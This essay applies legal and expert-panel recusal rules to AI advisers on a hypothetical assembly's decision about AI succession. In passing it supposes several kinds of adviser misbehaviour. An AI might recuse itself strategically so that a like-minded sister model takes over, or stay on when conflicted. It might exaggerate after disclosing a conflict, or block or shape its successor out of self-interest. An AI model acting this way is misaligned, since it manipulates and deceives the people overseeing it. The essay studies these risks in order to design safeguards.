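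Nobody alleged a deal between the two men. The US Supreme Court nevertheless held, by five votes to four, that the Constitution required Benjamin to withdraw, because the probability of actual bias was "too high to be constitutionally tolerable". The Court considered how large Blankenship's spending was compared with everyone else's, and whether he could foresee when he spent the money that his company's case would come before the new justice. Kennedy compared the situation to a man choosing the judge in his own case.

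A company that trains an AI adviser has far more influence over it than Blankenship had over Benjamin. On Kennedy's reasoning, the worst adviser the assembly could consult would be one whose developer hoped to build the successors and trained it when the assembly's decision was already expected. This would be true even if the developer had never given it instructions about succession.

In dissent, Chief Justice John Roberts objected that a standard based on a mere probability of bias gave judges no clear guidance on when to withdraw. Justice Antonin Scalia, also dissenting, added that lawyers would use it to remove judges they disliked, which would lower public confidence in the courts. Members of the assembly could likewise demand the withdrawal of any AI system that had produced an unwelcome forecast.

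### The Pinochet case

In October 1998 Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, was in Britain for medical treatment when Spanish authorities issued warrants for his arrest over crimes including torture and murder. The legal question was whether a former head of state had immunity. Amnesty International obtained permission to intervene and argued for the prosecution. On 25 November the House of Lords ruled by three votes to two, with Lord Hoffmann in the majority, that Pinochet was not immune.

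Pinochet's lawyers then learned that Hoffmann was an unpaid director and chairman of a charity that Amnesty controlled. Hoffmann was not a member of Amnesty and had no part in its policy, and the lawyers did not claim that he was actually biased. On 17 December a new panel of judges set the ruling aside.

Lord Browne-Wilkinson gave the main reasons. A judge who is a party to a case, or has a financial interest in it, is automatically disqualified unless he has properly disclosed the interest. If a judge has only a connection that might make him partial, such as a friendship with one side, a court must first consider how suspicious it looks. Browne-Wilkinson put Hoffmann among the automatic cases, although neither he nor Amnesty stood to make any money, because a shared cause could disqualify a judge just as a financial interest could. Amnesty wanted Pinochet to stand trial, and the charity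 had supported work on reports calling for the punishment of those responsible for past abuses in Chile.

According to Statewatch's *UK: Pinochet round two*, Hoffmann's vote had been decisive. When the Lords reheard the case in 1999, they again denied Pinochet immunity, but for far fewer charges. Neither Britain nor Spain could try him for crimes committed between 1973 and 1976, the worst years of the repression.

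An AI adviser could be in Hoffmann's position even if it stood to gain nothing. If its developer had trained it to care about the welfare of digital minds, it would have a cause that the assembly's decision might advance. Hoffmann's long training in setting bias aside did not prevent the ruling from being overturned, and a developer's assurance that it had trained its system to be impartial should carry no more weight.

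Pinochet's lawyers objected to a judge's undisclosed tie to Amnesty, but not to Amnesty joining the case and openly arguing against him. Courts therefore let an interested body argue its case as hard as it likes while keeping it away from the verdict, whereas a restricted advisory role would also limit how it argues.

### Who decides whether a judge withdraws

In the United States, the judge whose impartiality is in doubt usually decides whether to withdraw. Vermeule explains that a federal judge rules on a motion for her own recusal, and that higher courts review her ruling deferentially. Each Supreme Court justice decides on his own recusal, and nobody can review that decision. Orth argues that the court he examines has no constitutional authority to keep one of its justices off a case, even when that justice asks his colleagues to decide whether he should sit.

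Bassett and Perschbacher (2014), in *Perceptions of Justice*, write that judges are the first, and often the last, to assess their own bias, although legal systems around the world repeat the maxim that no man should be a judge in his own case. They add that people are bad at judging their own conduct when the person challenging them has different sensibilities.

In *Caperton*, Benjamin wrote four opinions explaining why he had no actual bias, and the Supreme Court did not question his sincerity. Kennedy objected, much as Thompson did, that people can misread their own motives and outsiders cannot check them. Two of Benjamin's colleagues did withdraw. One had gone on holiday with Blankenship on the French Riviera, and the other had publicly criticised Blankenship's part in the election. Benjamin, by then acting chief justice, picked their replacements.

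The usual defence of self-assessment is that a second judge takes time and money to bring in and knows less about the case than the first. Neither reason is strong for AI advisers. The assembly would face very few decisions as large as succession, so it would have the time and money for an outside check on each. The relevant facts concern how the system was built, and the system may know these no better than its auditors do.

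The blogger E. Yglesias, in *Should AI Learn When to Recuse Itself?*, considers self-report the weakest control because it relies on the AI system's honesty about the matter on which people are unsure whether to trust it. He proposes an alternative modeled on the US National Science Foundation's rules for reviewers of funding applications. The foundation defines conflicts of interest in advance, for example by where a reviewer works or whether the reviewer has recently written a paper with the applicant, and its staff check for them rather than leaving them to reviewers' own judgment.

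Yglesias proposes a similar register for AI, listing classes of decision to be flagged before anyone consults the model. In his example of an AI system that interviews job candidates, the register would include any post in the team that owns the system or with influence over which models the employer buys. The system could still conduct the interview but would not score the candidate. A named manager would decide and give reasons that the candidate could contest. In Finke and Casper's experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 happened to notice the conflict when it declined to advise on a boycott of its maker, but a register would have excluded the question whether or not the model noticed.

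Self-recusal also gives a capable system a way to influence the result. Yglesias warns that a system might withdraw so that the decision passes to an adjudicator more likely to favour it. Suppose one of the assembly's advisers favours S and knows members have begun to distrust it. It could step aside, seemingly on principle, so that a sister model with the same preference and a better reputation takes over. A system might also stay when it should withdraw, possibly without anyone being able to tell. A register of conflicts maintained by people would remove both opportunities, but only for conflicts that somebody had anticipated.

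### The duty to sit and the rule of necessity

Judges cannot step aside just because a case is awkward. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and training agency of the American federal courts, includes the balance between a duty to decide and a duty to withdraw in its ground rules for disqualification. It also includes the rule of necessity, which requires a judge with an interest in a case to hear it if nobody else can.

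The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Will* (1980) is the standard example. In four successive years, Congress stopped or cut cost-of-living raises due to senior federal officials, including federal judges. A group of district judges sued, arguing that this violated the Constitution's ban on reducing judges' pay while they are in office. Every federal judge, including all the justices, stood to gain if the suit succeeded.

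Under § 455, all of them should have withdrawn. The Court held that necessity prevailed, because Congress wrote the statute to replace one judge with another, and here no other judge was available. If every judge had withdrawn, the plaintiffs would have had no court and the public would have had no answer to an important constitutional question.

The judges won on two of the four years. In those years Congress acted on or after the first day of the financial year, when the pay rises were already in force, so it took away pay the judges were entitled to. In the other two years it acted earlier, and the judges lost only a rise they had not yet received. The mixed result is some evidence that judges with a personal stake can rule against themselves, but it cannot show that they drew the line where a disinterested judge would have.

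Vermeule doubts that the rule of necessity is necessary. He argues that if a case cannot proceed without making someone judge in his own cause, perhaps it should not proceed, and that federal courts often decline to hear cases for other reasons. The judges could have taken their complaint about pay to Congress like any other group of employees. The one justification he finds plausible is that if no court could hear challenges to cuts in judges' pay, politicians could use such cuts to punish judges for their rulings.

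If the assembly declined to hear the case, it would in effect choose D, because humans would stay in charge, just as existing law stays in place when a court refuses to rule. This may well be the right default, because members could return to the question later. But D is one of the three options before the assembly, and an adviser that feared replacement might want it, so refusing to decide would not remove the conflict of interest.

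### What impartiality costs

Vermeule argues that the maxim that no one should judge their own case is a half-truth. Legislators set their own salaries, and judges rule on the limits of judicial power. Agencies prosecute offenders under rules they wrote and then decide the cases. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed a medical board to investigate doctors, charge them and judge the charges, which is close to what Coke objected to in 1610. The Court reasoned that banning this combination would bring down too many procedures that worked well.

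He accepts that impartiality is valuable but thinks it competes with other goods, the most important here being knowledge. People with a stake in a question have the strongest reason to learn about it, so they are often the ones who know most. Courts balance impartiality and knowledge differently for jurors and judges. They choose jurors who know nothing about the case, but a judge who has come to dislike a defendant while hearing the evidence can usually stay on the case, because the court would otherwise lose what the judge has learned.

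Cost can also lead institutions to let interested parties judge. In the early rounds of local tennis tournaments, players call their own lines because referees are expensive. Each player has some reason to be fair, since the opponent can retaliate, but Vermeule observes that calls get worse towards the end of a match, when little time remains for retaliation. Two AI systems that checked each other's advice might show the same pattern. Each would have reason to keep the other honest while both expected to advise again, but would lose that reason if the assembly were about to choose S.

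He concludes that a conflict of interest is never enough on its own to reject an arrangement, because every alternative may have the same conflict, or avoiding it might do more harm than good. He also describes what he calls substitute protections, which leave an interested party with its power but reduce the damage. For example, the framers of the American Constitution let each house of Congress expel its own members but required a two-thirds majority.

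Vermeule's examples show that constitution-makers often tolerate self-judging. They are weaker evidence that it works well, and he admits that nobody can weigh these trade-offs precisely. Most of them also concern decisions that somebody can correct. Voters can remove a legislator who overpays himself, and Congress can amend a bad regulation. When he says that designers should take sensible precautions rather than the greatest possible ones, he assumes they can adjust those precautions later.

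### Finding a substitute for an AI system

Recusal improves a court's judgement only if the replacement lacks the conflict. Yglesias notes that such a replacement is normally easy to find, because conflicts differ from person to person. If one reviewer of a research proposal has written a paper with the applicant, for example, the panel can carry on with reviewers who have not.

Replacing one copy of an AI model with another copy of the same model would look like a recusal but change almost nothing. The second copy had the same training and the same developer, so whatever might have biased the first is also present in the second. If the assembly chose S, both copies would be equally likely to be among the successors.

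A model from a different company would lack the first model's tie to its developer, so it could replace the first where the conflict concerned only that company. It would be a less reliable substitute in decisions about succession, because models from competing companies can share a bias, as they did in Trabelsi and colleagues' experiments. A model built specially to be neutral could also be influenced by whoever built it. Vermeule describes the same difficulty with independent commissions that draw electoral districts, since the politicians who set them up can arrange their membership and powers. In 2011 Arizona's governor and senate dismissed the head of one such commission, whom the governor accused of favouring the other party.

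According to FindLaw's *28 U.S.C. § 455*, an American judge who has already put substantial work into a case and then discovers that they or their spouse owns shares in one of the parties can sell the shares and stay on the case, unless the outcome could substantially affect the shares' value. An AI developer might try something similar by promising that the adviser and its descendants would not be among the successors. But such a promise might give the adviser a reason to oppose S, and nobody could enforce it after S.

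Humans also have a stake in succession, and no disinterested body exists to decide, so necessity has to excuse them too. AI systems would need an argument other than necessity for a vote, such as a moral claim to take part. One could argue that necessity excuses them as well, since the rule is that when all judges would be disqualified, none is. But in *Will* the rule allowed judges to keep cases that were already theirs, and it gave no one a seat on the court.

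### Which decisions should trigger recusal

The four cases below could be entries in a register of the kind Yglesias proposes. In each, recusal means that an AI system neither makes the decision nor recommends an answer to whoever does.

If a company asks a model to recommend whether the company should retire it, the model should be recused. Its stake is as direct as Lord Cottenham's shareholding, which disqualified him whether or not he cared about it. The company's staff can easily take the model's place by reading the usage figures and deciding themselves. The next model in the series would be a poor substitute, because it would take over the old one's work. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the Supreme Court stopped a board of optometrists from hearing a case against competing optometrists on similar grounds. An unrelated model could advise on a single retirement, but not on a general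 policy such as retiring every model after three years, because that policy would affect its own future, just as the Alabama justice's vote affected his own lawsuit.

A model should also recuse itself from approving the training of its successor, whether it favours or opposes the successor. As Salib and Manheim argue, a model may have reason to block a successor, and one that did not want to block it might try to shape the successor's goals. A model that had helped plan the training would also be judging its own work. In *In re Murchison* (1955), a judge questioned witnesses in secret, charged two of them and then convicted both, and the Supreme Court set the convictions aside because he could not have been wholly disinterested. Recusal would lose a lot of expertise, since the model may understand the training plan better than its human reviewers do, but they could still ask it how the plan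 works and make the decision themselves. The rule should not cover programs that would never replace the model, such as a new speech recogniser.

Legal rights for AI systems, such as a right to own property or a right against deletion, would benefit AI systems as a class. Every capable AI system would have a stake in the decision, as every federal judge did in *Will*, so all of them should withdraw. They could not appeal to necessity, because a human legislature can decide the matter. The legislators have a stake too, since new rights might leave their voters with less money or power. Thomas Hobbes, whom Vermeule quotes, thought that no one was a fit arbitrator in his own cause, but that "if one be admitted to be judge, the other is to be admitted also".

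Hobbes's argument has some force if AI systems have interests that matter morally. It would then be unjust for humans to settle the question after hearing only their own side. One possible remedy, short of giving AI systems a vote, is for someone to argue openly for them, as Amnesty argued openly for a trial in the Pinochet hearing. Human advocates could do this if the legislature did not want to hear from the systems themselves. If a decision concerned a narrow right that affected only one kind of system, such as permission for medical programs to issue prescriptions, a model that will never practise medicine need not be recused.

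Every AI system able to form a view on full succession should be recused from the decision, because the stake is the largest possible, no AI substitute is clearly free of it, and a biased decision could not be corrected. Vermeule reports that James Wilson, a delegate to the US Constitutional Convention, was willing to let presidents pardon traitors because Congress could impeach a president who abused the power. After full succession, no Congress would have the power to impeach, so any protection has to work before the assembly decides.

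The assembly could require a two-thirds majority for S, as Congress does to expel a member. It could also require S to pass twice, with an election in between, so that voters could remove members whose reasons had come to look suspect. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment similarly delays a rise in congressional salaries until after the next election. Both requirements would also guard against human members who own shares in AI companies, whom a ban on AI votes would not affect.

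Recusing an AI system from a decision doesn't settle how much else it should do. A judge who withdraws from a case normally takes no further part, and the court loses little because the next judge can read the same file. If every AI system withdrew as completely from the assembly's work, members might have nobody who could tell them whether people could still run the power grid after ten years of L. Courts have little experience of that problem, but expert bodies have much more, because they sometimes keep conflicted experts in a limited role.

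## How expert bodies use advisers who have a conflict of interest

A scientific panel often cannot replace a conflicted member as easily as a court replaces a judge. The person who knows most about a chemical may have studied it with funding from its manufacturer, and excluding her removes her knowledge as well as her bias. Some bodies, including the International Agency for Research on Cancer and a group of American doctors who write treatment guidelines, therefore let conflicted experts speak but not decide. US drug committees sometimes let conflicted members vote. English magistrates rely on a legal adviser who normally has no conflict of interest, but whose role has much the same limits as the restricted role for AI.

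### Invited Specialists at the cancer agency

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes Working Groups of experts to judge whether a chemical, occupation or habit can cause cancer. Working Group members must have no conflict of interest. In *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation*, Cogliano, Baan and colleagues (2004), who worked at the agency, explain why it also created the role of Invited Specialist. The agency wanted the best-qualified experts and evaluations whose integrity nobody could question, but companies sponsored so many of the studies that it was becoming hard to have both.

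Under IARC's *Preamble* (2006), an Invited Specialist is an expert with essential knowledge and a real or apparent conflict of interest. Specialists may speak in the subgroups and the full meeting, and may write about "non-influential issues" in the section on exposure, such as a chemical's production volume. They may not chair the meeting or a subgroup, or write text that describes or interprets cancer data. They also may not take part in the evaluation, which the Working Group tries to decide by consensus and, according to Cogliano and colleagues, decides by majority vote if consensus fails.

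In 2004 the role was slightly wider. According to a table by Cogliano and colleagues, specialists could draft the exposure section without that limit and comment on members' drafts about cancer. A specialist could therefore tell a member that a study was weak, but could not write the text dismissing it.

IARC had good reason to be careful about the section on exposure, although it looks like plain description. If the workers in a study were barely exposed to a chemical, finding no extra cancers among them proves little about whether it causes cancer. IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) recommends that experts review how well each study measured exposure, because this can change how they interpret its results.

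Other IARC rules support the restriction on Invited Specialists. Participants declare their interests before the agency invites them and again when the meeting opens. The agency posts their names about two months ahead, which gives outsiders time to report undeclared conflicts. Someone unconnected with a study must write or review the summary of it. Specialists are usually a small minority. The 2018 meeting that revised these rules had 21 members and two Invited Specialists. The participant list for a meeting this year still includes a restriction on Invited Specialists (IARC, 2026).

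### Waivers on American drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs, and then makes the decision itself. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, a 2006 review, reports that the FDA did not prohibit committee members from having financial ties and regularly issued waivers. Officials considered whether the interest was too small to affect the member's integrity, and whether the need for the member's services outweighed the potential conflict. The second test is a looser version of the rule of necessity, because the member need not be irreplaceable.

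A member with a waiver could discuss the drug and vote on it like any other member. The main safeguard was disclosure. According to *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* by Public Citizen, an American consumer group critical of the agency, the FDA introduced new disclosure rules in January 2002 for meetings about specific products. The rules did not cover meetings about general issues. A debate on AI succession would count as a general issue, so an assembly that copied these rules would exempt its main business from them.

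The FDA has also focused on members' direct ties to companies. Its committees include a consumer representative and often a patient representative, who seldom have such ties but may belong to organisations that do. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* cites estimates that 68% of patient advocacy groups receive donations from drug, device or biotechnology companies. An AI adviser could have similar indirect ties if, for example, a developer had paid for the studies the adviser used for its forecasts.

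### The chest physicians' guideline reform

The American College of Chest Physicians publishes guidelines on preventing and treating blood clots. Its experts had often run the trials that the guidelines assessed. In *The vexing problem of guidelines and conflict of interest*, Guyatt, Akl and colleagues (2010) proposed treating intellectual conflicts as seriously as financial ones. A researcher who has published papers in favour of a treatment can have an intellectual conflict when a panel assesses that treatment, even if no company has paid her.

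The reform gave the main responsibility for each chapter to a methodologist, a specialist in judging evidence, who had no important conflict. *Intellectual Conflicts of Interest*, a post on a Lyme disease patients' website, quotes the reform's rule that panellists with an important conflict must stay out of the room while the others discuss and vote on the quality of the evidence or on any recommendation that the conflict affects. Those panellists could still help to gather and interpret the evidence beforehand.

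The chest physicians were stricter than IARC about the final discussion. An Invited Specialist can stay in the room and speak while the Working Group considers the evidence, but cannot join in its conclusion. A chest physician with a conflict of interest has to leave before the panel's final discussion, so she cannot answer last-minute objections or influence colleagues through her facial expressions.

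An expert panel can let a member with a conflict of interest vote on the questions that the conflict does not affect. The *2016 AHA/ACC Guideline on the Management of Patients With Lower Extremity Peripheral Artery Disease*, from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, includes a table that lists each panellist's interests and the sections on which they did not vote. The panel's vice chair, who had a stake in two companies, did not vote on parts of the third and fifth sections but could vote on the rest.

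### The legal adviser to magistrates

Lay magistrates in England and Wales are volunteers, usually without legal training, who try less serious criminal cases. A qualified legal adviser sits with them. *The Criminal Procedure Rules* require the adviser to give the magistrates any legal advice they need, whether or not they ask, including advice on how to reach a decision and the range of penalties. The adviser may question witnesses to clarify their evidence and must help the magistrates write down their reasons if necessary. But the adviser may not announce a verdict or sentence and must avoid appearing to argue for either side.

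Until 2023, the court's *Criminal Practice Directions* (2015) stated the limit more explicitly. The adviser could not take any part in finding the facts, but could remind magistrates of the evidence from notes taken during the hearing. The adviser could therefore tell them what a witness had said and what the law required, but not whether the witness was telling the truth.

Courts have worried about advisers joining magistrates when they leave the courtroom to reach a verdict. The solicitors' association LCCSA, in *R v Birmingham Magistrates' Court, ex parte Ahmed (1994)*, summarises a ruling that clerks, as advisers were then usually called, should not join magistrates who have withdrawn to consider a decision. The current rules let an adviser join them if necessary, but the adviser must then tell the parties what advice the magistrates received. The parties may comment on any legal advice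 given to the court.

In *Cooper v Wrexham Magistrates Court* (2010), which Hodder Education Magazines uses as an example for students, the magistrates had withdrawn to consider a charge of theft when they called in their clerk, and their chairman said they intended to acquit. A clerk who knows the intended verdict also knows which points of law might change it. An AI adviser that knew how each member of the assembly was leaning could likewise choose facts that might change their votes, without recommending an option.

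### The four schemes compared

The table applies the five kinds of contribution to the person whose role each scheme limits or, at the FDA, permits.

| Adviser | Facts | Consequences | Drafting | Advocacy | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IARC Invited Specialist | Yes | In discussion | Minor text on exposure only | On the evidence, but not in the evaluation | No |
| FDA member with a waiver | Yes | Yes | The agency writes the questions | Yes | Yes, but the agency decides |
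| Conflicted chest physician | Yes, before the final discussion | Yes, before the final discussion | No part in the final recommendation | Not in the final discussion | No |
| Magistrates' legal adviser | The law, and reminders of the evidence | The penalties available | Helps to write the reasons | On points of law only | No |

IARC and the chest physicians limit conflicted experts' contributions mainly by how close they come to the conclusion. At IARC, a conflicted specialist may give the meeting statistics on how widely factories use a chemical but may not write the paragraph that interprets a cancer study, although both consist of facts. The two schemes let the expert express a view on the evidence early on. A rule that let AI advisers state facts but not make recommendations would therefore be looser than IARC's because it would let them write the interpretive paragraph, but it would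 also be tighter because they could not give an early view.

An AI adviser's relationship with its audience most resembles a legal adviser's relationship with magistrates, who, like members of the assembly, often cannot check what they are told. But the law requires the legal adviser to be independent and impartial, and the adviser normally gains nothing from a conviction. The Invited Specialist's stake is closer to the AI adviser's, but she speaks to people who know the subject. An AI adviser on succession could have a conflict of interest like the specialist's and an audience that, like the magistrates, often cannot check its advice. None of the four schemes deals with that combination.

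### What the voting studies found

Most of the evidence on experts with conflicts of interest comes from FDA committees, because their members vote in public and disclose their interests. Peter Lurie of Public Citizen and his colleagues published the best-known study in 2006, using records of 221 meetings held by 16 drug committees between 2001 and 2004. According to HealthDay, 73% of the meetings had at least one member or voting consultant with a conflict, but only 1% of committee members withdrew. Nineteen percent of the consulting arrangements were worth more than $10,000.

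Lurie's team compared the votes of people with and without a conflict and found a relative risk of 1.1. They interpreted this to mean that each person with a conflict made the meeting 10% more likely to favour the drug under review, and said nobody would tolerate that much bias in a jury (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2006). They also found that without the conflicted members' votes, the margins in favour of the drugs would have been narrower, but the majority would not have changed in any of the meetings (Lenzer, *Conflicts of interest are common at FDA*).

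Both supporters and critics of the FDA cited the result in their favor. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* that supporters took it as proof that existing policies were working, although Lurie and his colleagues were leading critics of the agency.

The recalculation assumes that the other members would have voted the same way if their conflicted colleagues had never spoken. If a committee of 12 approves a drug by nine votes to three, with three conflicted members in the majority, the drug still passes by six to three without their votes. But if those three had persuaded three others during the discussion, a committee that never heard them would have rejected the drug by six votes to three. Lurie's method can detect the effect of a conflicted member's vote but not of what that member said. A restricted adviser speaks but does not vote, so the method would miss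 its influence.

The FDA later commissioned the contractor ERG to analyze votes from 2001 to 2008. ERG used Lurie's original data, among other material, and found no statistically significant relationship between members' ties to the company and their votes for approval.

Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) examined 15,739 votes on 1,168 questions, cast by 1,379 committee members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It separated members whose only financial tie was to the company sponsoring the drug from members with wider ties. According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, the first group tended to vote for the sponsor, while the second showed no such bias. Combining the two groups in one analysis could easily hide the effect.

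These studies cannot show that the money changed anyone's mind, because a company may hire consultants who already think well of its products and would have voted for the drug anyway. Either way, the sponsor gets a friendlier committee, so the cause matters less for choosing a panel than for choosing a remedy. If a member already favored the company's products, giving up her consulting fees would not change her opinion.

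If a similar pattern held for AI advisers, the safest would be those that stood to gain about equally from D, L and S, but nobody knows how to establish whether a system meets that condition.

The conflicted members in these studies could vote, so the studies don't answer the main question about restricted roles, which is how much influence an expert keeps when a panel lets her speak and then excludes her from the decision. There is little direct evidence on this. A good test would assign conflicted experts at random to some panels and not others, give every panel the same evidence, and compare the recommendations. The test would cost much less with AI advisers than with cardiologists.

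### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure is the easiest way to manage a conflict of interest, but it can make advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, reported an experiment in which students estimated the value of jars of coins. The estimators saw each jar briefly and from a distance. Other students, acting as advisers, had a better look and suggested a figure. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when their estimators were accurate, but others earned more when their estimators guessed high. The researchers told some estimators about this conflict.

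In one experiment, advisers who earned more when estimators guessed high suggested higher figures than advisers paid for accuracy. They suggested even higher figures when they knew the estimators would learn about the conflict. Estimators who learned about it trusted the advice a little less, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their guesses were less accurate than those of estimators who didn't know.

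The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest because they expect people to discount what they say, or because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Guilt may not be relevant to an AI adviser, but the first explanation could be. If a developer trained a system on whether people accepted its conclusions, the system could learn to overstate its case whenever it disclosed a conflict.

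The estimators at least knew that the advisers wanted a high number, but the assembly might not know which way an AI adviser leaned. Members would do better to use disclosure as IARC does, to limit what an adviser may do. The experiment is limited because it involved students, small payments and advisers with no professional reputation to protect. An adviser who expects to meet the same client for years has more reason to be careful, but an AI adviser on succession might not expect that.

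### Which conditions the assembly would have

The strongest feature of IARC's scheme is that Working Group members can correct the specialists who advise them. Members have usually published research on cancer and its causes, and they have read the studies under discussion, so someone is likely to notice if a specialist misdescribes a trial. The chest physicians gave their methodologists the job of catching such errors.

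The assembly could find people to check some claims. Port managers could confirm how often the AI systems overruled them last year, and engineers could test whether staff can still restart part of the power grid by hand. But human experts might know much less than the adviser about other claims, such as how AI systems would behave after people lost the power to switch them off, and any AI system brought in to check the adviser could have the same stake. Magistrates manage without expert knowledge partly because the parties can challenge the adviser's account of the law and a higher court can correct a mistake. Opposing teams of human experts could challenge the AI adviser in the assembly, but no higher body could reverse the result after S.

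A written record would be easier to arrange, and it matters most for private conversations. Cogliano and colleagues call attempts to influence a panel outside its meetings "particularly insidious", because the other participants cannot see them. IARC tells observers and third parties not to lobby participants, and asks participants to report any contact. If the assembly's 300 members each consulted an AI adviser privately, all of those conversations would take place outside the meeting. The assembly could publish them all or send every answer to every member. English courts similarly require advisers to disclose what they tell magistrates in private.

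The record should also show who contributed what. An IARC volume is the joint work of the whole group, with no individually authored sections, so a reader cannot trace a specialist's effect on the text. The assembly could easily use software to keep every draft and mark the passages that came from an AI system. Even a complete record would not show what the adviser left out.

A narrow question limits the harm a conflicted adviser can do. IARC asks whether something can cause cancer and makes no recommendation about regulating it, in keeping with the separation of risk assessment from risk management. The assembly's question is about as broad as possible, but members could divide it into smaller ones, such as how quickly staff lose the skills to run a port. The adviser would still have a conflict on every smaller question, because each answer would bear on whether to choose S, whereas the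 heart specialists could skip the votes on the sections where they had conflicts.

An adviser can also have a hidden stake in a narrow question. Cogliano and colleagues give the example of a dispute over whether a biological mechanism that causes tumours also operates in humans. The answer affects the chemical under review and can set a precedent for other chemicals that work the same way, so a scientist with ties to another manufacturer may have an unnoticed conflict. They advise organisers to identify the pivotal issues before choosing participants. Similarly, a finding that AI systems had run the port safely might set a precedent for handing the police over to AI, so an adviser with no interest in ports could still have a large interest in the finding.

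All of these bodies also make many decisions and can revisit them. IARC re-evaluates a substance when important new data appear, and Pham-Kanter needed 15 years of votes to find a bias that depended on the type of financial tie. The assembly would decide on S once at most. To learn how its AI advisers' interests affected their advice, it would first have to compare their advice with the outcomes of smaller decisions, such as whether to renew a limited transfer, while it could still replace the advisers.

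## Supplying facts

The narrowest restricted role would limit an AI adviser to stating facts. It could tell the assembly that the AI systems running a port overruled its human managers 212 times last year, but it could not forecast, draft options or recommend one.

One argument for this role is that people can check the facts an AI supplies. The port's managers, for example, could compare the figure of 212 with their own logs.

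The other argument is that the assembly still makes the value judgements. One member may think the 212 cases show that the managers had lost control of the port, while another may think the managers made 212 mistakes, and the count does not settle which of them is right. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) recounts the philosopher Carl Hempel's traditional view that a value judgement can neither support nor undermine a scientific hypothesis. If he was right, an adviser could establish the facts without making value judgements. The paper also discusses the philosopher Ernan McMullin, who thought that scientists need not weigh the practical consequences of accepting a theory, because the people who apply it should do that.

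This division of labour works for the port's logs. It is much harder to maintain for the facts that would matter most to a decision on succession, such as whether the successors could feel anything.

### How sure an adviser has to be

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgements even when they only report findings. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Most people would demand far more evidence about the drug. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded before they accepted that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable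 chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk", a term that Douglas traces to Hempel. An adviser that told the assembly "these successors have experiences" would be taking that risk on the members' behalf. Members would not know whether it had needed to be 60% or 99% sure before saying so.

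Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that had passed a test on a sample. The evidence might be good enough for inoculating a pet monkey but not a child. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will serve either the vet or the doctor badly, but giving both the same probability lets each make the right decision.

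Jeffrey's standard for a rational choice is to pick the action with the higher expected value, and for a claim that is either true or false this gives a simple threshold. Let p be the probability that the claim is true. Let L1 be the loss from acting on the claim if it is false, and L2 the loss from not acting on it if it is true. The expected loss from acting is (1 − p) × L1, and the expected loss from not acting is p × L2. Acting is better when the first is smaller than the second, which happens when

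p > L1 / (L1 + L2).

Members do not need to put a price on either loss, because only the ratio between them matters.

Suppose the adviser estimates a 40% probability that the successors have experiences, and the assembly is considering whether to forbid developers from running possibly painful experiments on them. If the successors feel nothing, the ban slows some research for no benefit. If they do feel something, the lack of a ban could allow a great deal of suffering, which members might consider nine times as bad as the slowed research. The ban is then justified at any probability above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, so at 40% the assembly should adopt it.

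Now suppose that some members would choose full succession only if the successors had experiences. If they acted on the claim and it was false, the future might belong to machines for which nothing matters, and nobody could reverse the choice. If they held back and the claim was true, the only loss would come from the delay, since S remains possible after D. Members who thought the first loss 99 times as bad as the second would have a threshold of 99 / (99 + 1), or 99%. A probability of 40%, which is enough to justify the ban, is far too low to justify S.

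If the adviser simply stated that the successors have experiences, it would therefore mislead some members, whatever standard of proof it had used. If that standard suited the ban, members thinking about S would mistake a 40% probability for near certainty.

Jeffrey pointed out that bettors can match their stake to their confidence, while someone walking onto a frozen lake cannot choose to fall only partway in. A limited transfer lets the assembly risk less than everything. But it would mostly show how the successors behaved, which might be weak evidence about whether they felt anything.

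### Judgements inside the data

Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists should report only probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 40% accepts the hypothesis that it is 40%, and that accepting any hypothesis takes a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also conceded that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability. An adviser estimating the probability that a machine has experiences would have to start from some theory of what produces experience, and a different theory could change the estimate from 40% to 5% or 80%.

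Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* accepts that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion as it applies to scientists who advise policy makers. *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) argues that scientific enquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

Douglas gives the most useful evidence for an assembly, because she shows where the judgements occur. Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, by Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical. They dosed rats for two years and then looked for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the liver results from the female rats.

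Pathologists have examined the same liver slides at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours each time. Kociba's team counted first, Robert Squire recounted for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and a panel of seven pathologists recounted in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The panel used new categories meant to make such judgements clearer, but its members still disagreed and settled the doubtful cases by majority vote. Their count led Maine to relax its regulation.

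A pathologist who classes every borderline growth as harmless will make dioxins look safer than they are and may endanger public health, while classing them all as cancerous will exaggerate the danger and may make industry pay for needless regulation. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally help, but here an expert could identify the heavily dosed rats because their livers showed obvious signs of poisoning.

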